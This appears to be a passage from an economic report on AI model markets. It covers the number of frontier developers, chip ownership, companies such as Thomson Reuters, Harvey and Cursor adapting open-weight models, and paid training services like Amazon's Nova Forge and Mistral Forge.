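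The formula gives too few developers at the frontier. OpenAI's research compute alone cost about $8 billion in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and if research again took half, its fixed costs would be at least $25 billion. A $100 billion market would then have room for two such developers, but there are five. If all five spent $25 billion a year, they would break even only if customers spent $625 billion a year.

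The extra companies survive because they don't depend on selling models. Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising, and investors cover the losses of others in the hope of a much larger market. The free-entry model assumes that companies leave when they lose money, but that hasn't happened yet at the frontier. If the market doesn't grow as investors expect, some of the five will probably leave or cut back.

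For small base models, the formula gives about 100 developers if a programme costs $10 million a year and the market is $100 billion. That is within the range of 70 to 120 organizations inferred from Epoch AI's data, but the match is mostly coincidence, because many small trainers are universities or public institutes that don't depend on sales, and none of them competes for the whole market.

Falling costs may bring in fewer developers than the formula seems to imply. If the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, the number of developers that can afford to offer it should double every year, as long as customers spend the same amount on it. But that spending falls too, because customers move to better models and developers of open-weight models offer the older level for free. An entrant that can now afford to match a two-year-old model may therefore find that nobody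 will pay for it.

### When spending buys quality

The Cournot calculation assumes that technology sets the fixed cost, F. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that in many industries companies choose it. A salt producer has to build a plant of a certain size and gains little by spending more, so a larger market can support more producers. A breakfast cereal maker can win customers by advertising more than its rivals. Those customers are worth more in a larger market, so every company spends more on advertising as the market grows. The fixed cost therefore rises with the market, and the number of companies stays small.

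Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could be very fragmented if companies advertised little, but in industries with heavy advertising the leading companies kept a substantial share however large the market became.

The same idea fits into the Cournot model. Suppose that customers care about quality per dollar, and that raising quality by 1% raises a developer's fixed cost by β%. If each developer chooses its quality and entry is free, the number of developers satisfies:

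N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

Market size does not appear in this equation. With β at 4, the market supports 3.7 developers whether customers spend $100 billion or $1 trillion. If customers spend ten times as much, each developer spends ten times as much on quality and no new developers enter. A higher β means that quality is harder to buy, so developers stop raising their spending on it sooner and the market supports more of them. It supports five at a β of 6.4 and nearly seven at a β of 10.

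Cheaper training does not change the equation's result either. If better chips and methods halve the cost of every level of quality, each developer buys more quality with the same money, and the number of developers stays the same. This fits the frontier since 2020 fairly well, as the cost of a given ability has fallen severalfold a year while the leading training runs have become 3.5 times as expensive each year.

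Spending has also followed revenue, as it should if Sutton's argument is right. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending reportedly doubled the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of frontier trainers stayed at five. But one year is a short test, and the count of five relies partly on old estimates for Google and Meta.

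Sutton's argument depends on two conditions that hold only partly in AI. The first is that spending more must give a company a lasting lead. In mid-2026 DeepSeek was less than a year behind the best model, with about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known run. If followers can match a leader's quality cheaply by learning from its published methods or training on its outputs, heavy spending gives a lead of only months, which weakens the reason to spend and leaves more room for followers.

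The other condition is that customers want broadly the same thing. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton gave flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, as an example of a market where they don't. Flowmeter makers spend heavily on research, but different uses call for different kinds of meter. A company that outspends its rivals on one kind therefore doesn't win customers who need another, and the industry has many producers. A developer that trains on protein sequences or on a language that the leading labs neglect is in a similar position. Customers for general-purpose chatbots and coding tools, like buyers of breakfast cereal, seem to want much the same thing.

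In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek made a related prediction about AI. They argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Their reasons were that training is a huge fixed cost, serving another customer costs comparatively little, and one model can do many jobs. They expected intense competition among developers behind the frontier.

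The second half of the prediction has held up well. Prices behind the frontier are low, and many developers release their weights for free. The first half has not come true so far, since no developer has a clear lead at the frontier. One reason may be that serving customers is expensive. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running its products. The larger this share, the less a company saves by spreading its training costs over more customers, and the weaker the case for natural monopoly. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra described competition among the leading developers as fierce but still saw a risk that the market would tip toward one of them.

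### Three companies that stopped

In 2024, three well-funded American start-ups gave up training their own large models within six months of each other. One was Inflection, which had raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, said later that year that it was no longer trying to compete with the labs building the next generation of models.

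Adept, which was building software agents that operate a computer, had raised about $415 million. In June 2024 it announced that continuing to build its own foundation models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several of his colleagues, and licensed Adept's technology. Adept is a weaker example than Inflection of a company leaving the frontier, because its published models were small, at around eight billion parameters.

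Character.AI ran a popular service for chatting with fictional characters, using models it had pretrained itself. In August 2024 Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models. Its interim chief executive, Dom Perella, told the Financial Times that it had stopped competing to train frontier models because doing so had become "insanely expensive".

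The price of a single run can't have forced the three companies out. H100s cost roughly $2.20 to $3.10 an hour on one-year contracts in the first half of 2024, so a run of 10^25 FLOP, the size of Inflection's largest, would have cost about $15 million to $22 million. Inflection had raised at least 60 times that much, but it couldn't afford to keep up with rivals whose spending multiplied every year, the mechanism Sutton described. None of the three had a large, profitable business to fund that spending. Microsoft, Amazon and Google did, and they ended up with the three companies' leading researchers.

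Many start-ups made a different choice. Mistral and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, still pretrain their own models, and xAI, founded the same year, trained the largest known model. All three had to find backers willing to keep funding them.

### Who has the chips

If fixed spending determines which developers keep competing, the distribution of chips should reflect that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers use for research, training and running their products, measured in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip).

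| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as many chips as SpaceXAI, which trained the largest known model. A near-monopoly would be much more lopsided. The estimates leave out Chinese developers and are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between their AI labs and other businesses.

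Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use, some of it from competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX has its own AI lab that competes with Anthropic. The deal suggests that a developer with strong sales can outbid one that already owns the hardware.

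The world has enough chips for many more organizations to train a large base model. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents out of an estimated 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. The remaining six to ten million chips run recommendation systems and open-weight models, serve cloud customers, and train everyone else's models. A hundred thousand of them could complete about 35 training runs of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

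Getting hold of GPUs is harder. AI labs sign four- or five-year contracts for whole data centers, and smaller customers compete for what is left. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and half of the providers it asked had none. Some customers on multi-year contracts were paying more than 20% up front, which is an obstacle for a university or a young company. The oversupply reported in November should make access easier, at least for smaller clusters.

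The leading labs' share of the world's chips is also growing. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. They could not sustain that growth for the full five years. Quadrupling every year would require the whole industry's investment in chips and data centers, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

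Epoch AI doubts that this is possible unless economic growth accelerates enormously, so the race in spending will probably slow within a few years. A slowdown would help followers, because the cost of staying near the frontier would rise more slowly. But it would come when two or three companies hold most of the chips that followers need to rent.

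## Why do some companies train their own models while most do not?

Most companies that use AI don't train a model because they use too little AI to recoup the cost, and because they can save money by switching to a cheaper existing model. Those that do train usually want to cut a very large bill, add knowledge that public models lack, or protect themselves from a supplier that could cut them off. Nearly all of them start from an open-weight model, so they are modifiers rather than independent trainers. Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Cursor have published enough detail to place them on the ladder.

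| Company | Model | Starting point | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Thomson | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B | 3, continued pretraining |
| Harvey | Tenet | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2, light fine-tuning |
| Cursor | Composer 2 and 2.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 3, continued pretraining |
| Cursor with SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | A new base model | Probably 6, frontier training |

### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters sells legal databases and tax software and owns the Reuters news agency. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the company first tried light fine-tuning, which improved models on the tasks it trained them for but made them worse at others. It then built its own model, Thomson, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B.

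The team continued pretraining the Qwen model on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb this took about 2×10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold for a small base model. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to teach the model to research questions with search tools and cite its sources.

Training on new text tends to make a model forget what it knew. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that gentler training reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less about law. The team instead trained hard on the new text, then averaged the resulting parameters with those from before that stage, giving the older ones more weight. After the same amount of post-training, these models did better than the gently trained ones on both legal and general tests.

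The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chips. The whole effort cost about $40 million over two years, including staff, experiments and payments to experts, so the final run was about 1% of the total. GPT-5's run was roughly the same share of OpenAI's research budget. The technical team had about 30 people and could draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion tokens of the company's own content.

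On the team's own legal tests, Thomson averaged 78.4%, compared with 73.3% for the Qwen model it is based on and 78.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 78.1% without any training by Thomson Reuters. Thomson may still be cheaper to run. It also scored 97.3% for political neutrality, up from the Qwen model's 51.5%, which matters to the owner of a news agency. Its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%.

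Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the inference (running models to answer requests) in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for lawyers. CoCounsel uses Thomson mainly to read large collections of contracts, for example before a merger, and still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work.

### Harvey

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, found in 2025 that several newer general models did better than its original system on some legal tasks. It responded by using models from several suppliers instead of building its own, according to Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI*.

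A year later, the cost of those models had become a serious problem. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, relays a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about −50% by June. This means the direct cost of serving customers rose from about 50 cents to about $1.50 per dollar of revenue. Customers began using Harvey's AI agents much more after an update in March, and the company says its token usage rose twentyfold during the year.

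Harvey released Tenet in August, and its margin turned positive again. Bloomberg's sources also credited other changes in how the company uses AI. Harvey declined to comment on its finances. The margin figures come from unnamed people, so they are less certain than the technical details.

Harvey post-trained Tenet together with Fireworks AI. They used LoRA, which keeps Kimi K3's own parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The model worked through about 1,750 invented legal assignments, each with documents and a checklist, and another AI model graded the results.

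This took about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. At $7.99 per chip-hour, the price Sarı found for the slightly older B200, that would cost about $1.7 million. Thomson Reuters had at most 368 B200s, so its three-week final run can't have used more than about 185,000 chip-hours. A company on rung 2 can therefore spend more on a training run than one on rung 3.

Tenet completed almost twice as many of Harvey's test assignments as plain Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, which implies that it still fully completed only about a fifth of them. To pass an assignment, a model has to satisfy every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 50 items. Anthropic has pointed out to investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest work.

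### Cursor

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2 after testing how well candidate models knew programming, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they ran, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. It used the same base for Composer 2.5 but trained the new version on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

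In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. Cursor estimated that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, which implies that Composer 2 used about 2.3×10^25 FLOP. Ten times that would be well above the frontier threshold of 5×10^25 FLOP.

In July 2026 SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.5. They took a newly pretrained model and trained it further on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*. SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August. Cursor went from modifying a Chinese model to helping train a frontier model in about four months. It did so by joining a company that already trained frontier models, so the number of independent trainers did not change.

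Cursor also lost a supplier because of the purchase. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12, and that it would not supply its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to past breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

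### When training pays for itself

A company that rents a model pays for every token, so its bill grows with use. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes owning a model as a way to turn this variable cost into a fixed one. The company then needs enough volume to cover the fixed cost. If F is the yearly cost of the training programme and s is the amount saved on each token, the break-even volume is:

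V = F/s

Thomson Reuters' $40 million over two years is $20 million a year. If its own model saved $2 per million tokens, the model would have to process 10 trillion tokens a year to break even. Harvey's test of due diligence, in which a model checks a company's documents before a merger, includes document sets of up to 80 million tokens. Ten trillion tokens equals 125,000 sets of that size.

| Yearly programme cost | $0.50 saved per million tokens | $2 saved | $10 saved |
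|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4 trillion tokens a year | 1 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| $20 million | 40 trillion | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| $100 million | 200 trillion | 50 trillion | 10 trillion |

Harvey processes 13 trillion tokens a month, according to 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026). That is 156 trillion a year, more than 15 times the break-even volume in the example. But few companies can move all their work to their own model. If Tenet processed 5% to 10% of Harvey's tokens, the share Thomson has in CoCounsel, that would be about 8 to 16 trillion a year, and a $20 million programme would roughly break even.

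Judging by Harvey's figures, saving $2 per million tokens also seems realistic. The Next Web puts Harvey's revenue at more than $350 million a year. At a margin of −50%, serving its customers would cost about $525 million, or $3.40 per million tokens if all of it went on models. Saving $2 would cut that by about 60%. The estimate is rough because the revenue, margin and token figures come from slightly different months and some of the cost is for things other than models.

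The average saving per token is much less than the $35 per million difference between public output prices. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). But agents process far more input tokens than output tokens, and input tokens are cheaper. Composer 2.5's input price, for example, is a fifth of its output price.

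Instead of training its own model to replace an expensive closed one, a company could rent an existing open-weight model, and many have saved a lot that way. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder said was ten times cheaper. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56%, with a 2% loss of quality, after it began sending work to different models according to difficulty. Uber halved its cost per AI session with a mixture of cheaper models and better settings.

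The formula should therefore use the saving compared with the cheapest existing model that can do the job. For Tenet, that saving is negative, since Fireworks AI puts Tenet's cost at $5.92 per test assignment, compared with $5.62 for plain Kimi K3. Harvey could have cut its costs slightly more by switching to plain Kimi K3, so the benefit of the training was better work. If Tenet completes almost twice as many assignments at about the same price, the cost of each completed assignment falls by almost half. How much that is worth depends on how easily a lawyer can tell a complete assignment from an incomplete one.

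Training saves more money when it lets a small model replace a large one. Harvey and its partners trained a version of GLM-5.2 to extract information from contracts, and Harvey reports that it gives slightly better answers than the strongest competing models at about a tenth of the cost. Harvey and a partner also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a simulated law firm's files, and it cut the cost per query by 90%. Pinterest, which post-trains open models on its own data, says they cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models.

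Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer service, sends 80% of customer queries to its own models. These queries are numerous and similar, so a small specialized model can handle many of them. Law firms bring Harvey more varied work, and Harvey still sends the most difficult tasks to large closed models.

The programme cost also recurs, because models go out of date. Gabe Pereyra, Harvey's co-founder, said in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that Harvey had not found post-training worthwhile earlier because the next pretrained model soon matched the gains. Strong open models such as Kimi K3 changed his mind, since a company can now post-train a base model that is already near the frontier. But newer models could still erase the gains. Thomson's 0.3-point lead over GLM-5.2 in law would disappear if the next open model were only slightly better.

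### Private knowledge

C3 AI, which sells business software, wanted models to write code for its proprietary system, which doesn't appear in public training data. Models that looked up the documentation passed 11% of its coding tests, according to Lorica. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60%, but each answer took roughly two minutes. C3 AI now trains its own model, Narwhal, and has rebuilt it on better open models over five generations.

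Other companies with unusual data have made similar choices. Abridge is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights, and Cisco continued pretraining a small Llama model on cybersecurity text. Morgan Stanley fine-tuned a tool on its own code to translate old programming languages into plain English. The bank estimates that the tool has saved developers 280,000 hours, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026).

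A company may not be free to use the private data it holds. Law firms' files are confidential, so Harvey couldn't train on them. Instead, Harvey's lawyers used AI to generate realistic cases with problems planted in them, and outside specialists improved the documents. Tenet therefore contains no private client knowledge, and a competitor could create a similar dataset by hiring its own lawyers.

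Chen and colleagues also tried to show how much private data helps. In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, most clearly on legal questions. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases during the test, while the other systems could search only the web, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training on private data from the benefit of looking it up.

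The best-known cautionary example is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg pretrained from scratch and described in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens, about half of them financial. By the rule of thumb, training took about 1.7×10^23 FLOP, enough for it to count as a small base model. Renting the chips for this training would cost about $320,000 at late-2026 prices.

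OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper on BloombergGPT. Later in 2023, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models on financial tasks. On a test of multi-step questions about company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 had no special financial training, but its general reasoning was much better. Companies that now start from Kimi or Qwen avoid this problem because they add their private knowledge to a model that already has strong general abilities.

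### Fear of being cut off

A model supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model or start competing with its customers. In 2026 OpenAI hired the founder of a contract-management company to lead its legal business, and Anthropic released a tool that reviews documents for lawyers. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, was buying models from both companies. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has argued that closed models give their suppliers too much power. He cites Anthropic's decision to cut off the coding company Windsurf from its models while Anthropic was building its own coding tool. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral sells an alternative, but the risk he describes is real.

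Governments can also interrupt the supply. Some developers told Palazzolo, in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, that they had been hurt by building products on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew soon after release. European law offers little protection. European cloud customers have had the right to switch providers since September 2025, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the rules don't cover a supplier that decides to leave. It is also unsettled whether the rules apply to AI models at all.

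Matt Kraning, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, argues that whether to own a model is the wrong question, and that in many cases building one gives a company only the appearance of independence (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ*). Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it gains when companies keep renting closed models.

The cases partly support Kraning. Harvey still needs Claude Opus, and Thomson handles at most a tenth of the work in CoCounsel. Under Kimi K3's license, companies that offer models as a service and have revenue above $20 million a year also need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Harvey's revenue is far above that, though its product may not count as such a service.

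Chen and colleagues accept that Thomson Reuters has no control over the data Alibaba used to train Qwen. They see independence as a matter of degree, and argue that the original dependence will matter less as Thomson Reuters builds each new model on its own previous one. Holding the weights protects a company from losing its current model but doesn't guarantee access to later base models, and without better ones the company may gradually fall behind its competitors.

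### Companies that buy, and companies that pretrain

Apple can afford to train its own frontier models but has chosen to use Google's, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. Apple made more than $100 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year, and it had already pretrained the small models that run on its phones. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so it can use a competitor's model without giving up its main business.

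Some software companies that pretrained general models have stopped. Databricks gave up on its DBRX model because costs stayed too high, and ServiceNow stopped updating its model in favor of other companies' models, according to the research firm Forrester. The specialized models that have appeared since are mostly post-trained open-weight models. They include Travelers' model for insurance underwriting and Optimizely's models for marketing.

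Few companies outside the AI industry pretrain from scratch. Of the thirteen developers known to have trained a large base model, Aramco is the only one from outside the technology industry. At a smaller scale, public funding can help. In *Mecellem Models*, Uğur, Göksu and colleagues (2026) trained Turkish legal models from scratch on a Spanish supercomputer, with computing time from a European public programme.

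In September 2026, Ramp, which makes corporate cards and spending software, was considering training its first model, having raised $750 million in June. Karim Atiyeh, its co-chief executive, said the idea had made no sense a year earlier but that "it's starting to make a lot more sense now". His remarks don't indicate how much of the training Ramp would do itself. It could choose post-training, as Harvey did, or pay for a training service, as Reddit did.

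Few surveys have measured how many companies train their own models. Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies in autumn 2024 and found that only 9% of the models they ran in production had been fine-tuned. The survey predates the strong open models that changed Harvey's calculation, so the share may well be higher now. Forrester's analysts still call the release of post-trained models by most businesses "a relative trickle", but that is their judgment, not a survey result.

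In July 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that half of the models businesses use would be specialized for a field by 2027, up from 1% in 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Will Companies Build Or Buy Their GenAI Models?* (2025). Even if the prediction is right, we can't infer much from it about how many businesses will train models, because a business can use a specialized model that another company trained. Law firms that use Tenet, for example, are using a specialized model that Harvey trained from Moonshot's base model.

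## What do paid training services change?

So far, customers of paid training services have mostly modified existing models, and very few have become independent trainers. Customers of Amazon's Nova Forge always start from a model that Amazon has pretrained. Mistral's service, also called Forge, covers pretraining, but none of its named customers is known to have trained a model from random weights.

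Paid training services have a larger effect on who can enforce rules. When a company trains a model on Nova Forge, Amazon stores it, filters its use and can cut off access. Moonshot has no such control over the models that Harvey and Cursor built from its open weights.

### How Nova Forge works

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched Nova Forge in December 2025 and told CNBC it would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). Subscribers get checkpoints, or copies of Amazon's Nova models saved at different points in training.

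AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes the steps for training a model. The customer picks a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, mid-training or post-training, uploads its own data, and mixes in datasets that Amazon has selected. Training runs on AWS's chips. The customer can add reinforcement learning, using its own software to score the model's attempts, and then imports the finished model into Bedrock, AWS's service for running models.

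The best checkpoint depends on the customer's data. In Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a conference session, AWS product manager Karan Bhandarkar advises companies with a modest set of example questions and answers to start from the post-trained checkpoint, which puts them on rung 2 of the ladder. He advises companies with vast amounts of raw text to start from the pretraining checkpoint, which puts them on rung 3.

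An early checkpoint helps because it is saved before developers lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They keep the rate high for most of pretraining and lower it toward the end so that the parameters settle. Open-weight base models are usually saved after the rate has dropped, so a company that trains one on new text faces the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as Thomson Reuters did.

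Nova Forge customers mix Amazon's training data with their own to limit how much general knowledge the model loses while it learns a new field. Companies that start from an open-weight model can rarely mix in its original training data, because developers seldom publish it.

AWS's main evidence for the early checkpoint comes from inside Amazon, so an outside test would be more convincing. Amazon's retail AI team built a model from the pretraining checkpoint. It scored about 10% higher than the team's existing model on a test of shopping knowledge, and its general language scores also rose.

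The subscription doesn't include the chips. For continued pretraining of the first Nova Lite model, AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* lists 16 servers with eight H100s each. Running all 128 chips for a week would take about 21,500 chip-hours, or about $59,000 at $2.74 an hour. That much computing comes to about 3×10^22 FLOP, slightly more than Thomson Reuters used to continue pretraining its Qwen model. A company can therefore buy a run of that size for well under $200,000, including the subscription, unless AWS charges far more than $2.74 an hour for its chips. Staff, data and experiments cost extra, and at Thomson Reuters they made up nearly all of the bill.

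### Reddit's moderation model

Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, wanted a single model that captured how each community enforces its rules. At the AWS session, the Reddit engineer Rosa Català said that training a separate model for every community was impractical. When a new kind of abuse appeared, Reddit needed days or weeks to collect data, train a model and deploy it.

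Reddit began with light fine-tuning, using labeled examples that went from simple to difficult. The new model replaced several older systems and outperformed them. Precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, rose by 26 percentage points. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model catches, rose by 16%. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, so Reddit's staff can review doubtful cases first.

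Reddit then moved to Nova's pretraining checkpoint and mixed its own conversations with Amazon's data. Català said the extra knowledge reduced the labeling and fine-tuning the model needed afterward. The precision and recall figures come from the earlier stage, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of early checkpoints, the part of Nova Forge that ordinary fine-tuning services lack.

The same is true of most customers that AWS quotes on its product page. The drug discovery company Nimbus Therapeutics, the coding agent developer Cosine, and Sony all describe fine-tuning, mostly with reinforcement learning. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries describes a two-stage process, after which its model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one coding test. AWS sells access to early checkpoints, but most of the results it has publicized come from late ones.

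### What Amazon keeps

AWS tells customers that every model they build stays theirs. In its May 2026 service terms, AWS gives them exclusive use of their custom Nova models and promises not to access those models except to run the service or comply with the law.

Exclusive use of a model gives a customer less control than possessing its weights. AWS saves the checkpoints in storage that it manages, and customers can evaluate them there or run them on Bedrock. Since February 2026, customers have also been able to run them on SageMaker Inference, another AWS service. Customers can't log in to the main training machine, according to AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models*, and the service terms forbid them to extract weights from AWS's AI services. A customer that leaves AWS can take its data but apparently not its model.

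AWS's safety controls also continue after training. According to *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, AWS may run classifiers, programs that label content by type of harm, on all of a custom model's inputs and outputs. No person reads the text. If the classifiers find a likely violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain, and it may suspend a customer that doesn't respond or comply.

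AWS lets customers with an approved business need loosen the filters for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but not the protections for children and privacy, according to *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). For example, a company that tests its clients' defenses against hackers may need a model that writes attack code, and a moderation model has to read abusive posts. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, only the first generation of Nova Lite and Nova Pro allows these adjustments, and Amazon's Nova team must approve each request to join Nova Forge. Amazon can therefore turn a customer away before any training starts.

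### Mistral Forge

Mistral launched Forge in March 2026 as a challenge to the large cloud companies, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. Mistral AI's *Forge* advertises tools for every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so customers can use their own data at any stage. Customers who license the tools can run them on their own chips, which lets them keep the weights in their own data centers and change cloud providers without losing the model.

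Mistral also sends engineers to work inside the customer's organization. Elisa Salamanca, a Mistral executive, said that businesses usually lack the expertise to design good tests of a model and judge whether they have enough data, according to Business Ghana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI*. The engineers supply that expertise, and the customer presumably retains some of it after they leave.

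The first customers were:

- ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines
- Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment company
- the European Space Agency
- Reply, an Italian consulting company
- DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defense research organization
- HTX, which develops technology for Singapore's police and other home affairs services

Most of these organizations hold secret or commercially sensitive data, which makes training on their own chips attractive. ASML is weaker evidence of demand than the others because it led Mistral's Series C funding round and gains if Forge succeeds. Ericsson counts as a modifier because its known work with Mistral adapted Codestral, a coding model Mistral had already trained, to modernize old code.

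Mistral has much less control than Amazon after training. If a model runs on the customer's hardware, Mistral can't filter its inputs or switch it off. Any limits have to come from the license or from filters that the customer chooses to install. That freedom is probably a large part of the appeal for a defense laboratory.

### Pretraining as a service

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that rents out chips and builds training software, has helped at least one customer, Arcee AI, pretrain a model from random weights. Arcee is an American start-up that used to adapt other companies' open models for businesses. For its Trinity Large model, released in January 2026, Prime Intellect supplied a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, and another company, DatologyAI, prepared the data.

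Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its pretraining took about 1.3×10^24 FLOP, thirteen times the threshold for a small base model. Arcee put the total cost of Trinity Large and the smaller Trinity models at about $20 million, including staff and data. Arcee paid other companies for much of the work, but it is an independent trainer because it made its own base model and decided on the design and release.

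Other laboratories sell help with modifying existing models. OpenAI built a custom model for Harvey in 2024 by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law to one of its own models. That custom model was part of Harvey's original system, which newer general models later outperformed. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, offers a service called Tinker that fine-tunes open-weight models and lets customers download the results.

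Amazon has moved in the same direction. Alongside Nova Forge, AWS now sells help with customizing open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Amazon also released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026, which customers can adapt and run on their own hardware (Amazon, 2026). A company no longer has to leave Amazon to keep its model's weights.

### New trainers or new modifiers?

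Public sources name fifteen customers of the two Forge services, nine for Nova Forge and six for Mistral's. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) listed Booking.com, Cosine, Nimbus, Nomura Research Institute, OpenBabylon, Reddit and Sony as Nova Forge customers at launch. AWS has also named GlobalFoundries and the software company Appian. The true total is probably larger, since many companies don't want their projects known, but neither AWS nor Mistral appears to have published a total.

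If all fifteen counted as new trainers, they would add between an eighth and a fifth to the 70 to 120 organizations that have trained a small base model. Most of the fifteen shouldn't count, for the reasons given in the answers to the questions about independence.

| | Nova Forge | Mistral Forge on the customer's chips | Arcee with Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the customer's data enters | After Amazon's pretraining, or later | Any stage | From the start of pretraining |
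| Who made the base model | Amazon | Mistral, in the known case | Arcee |
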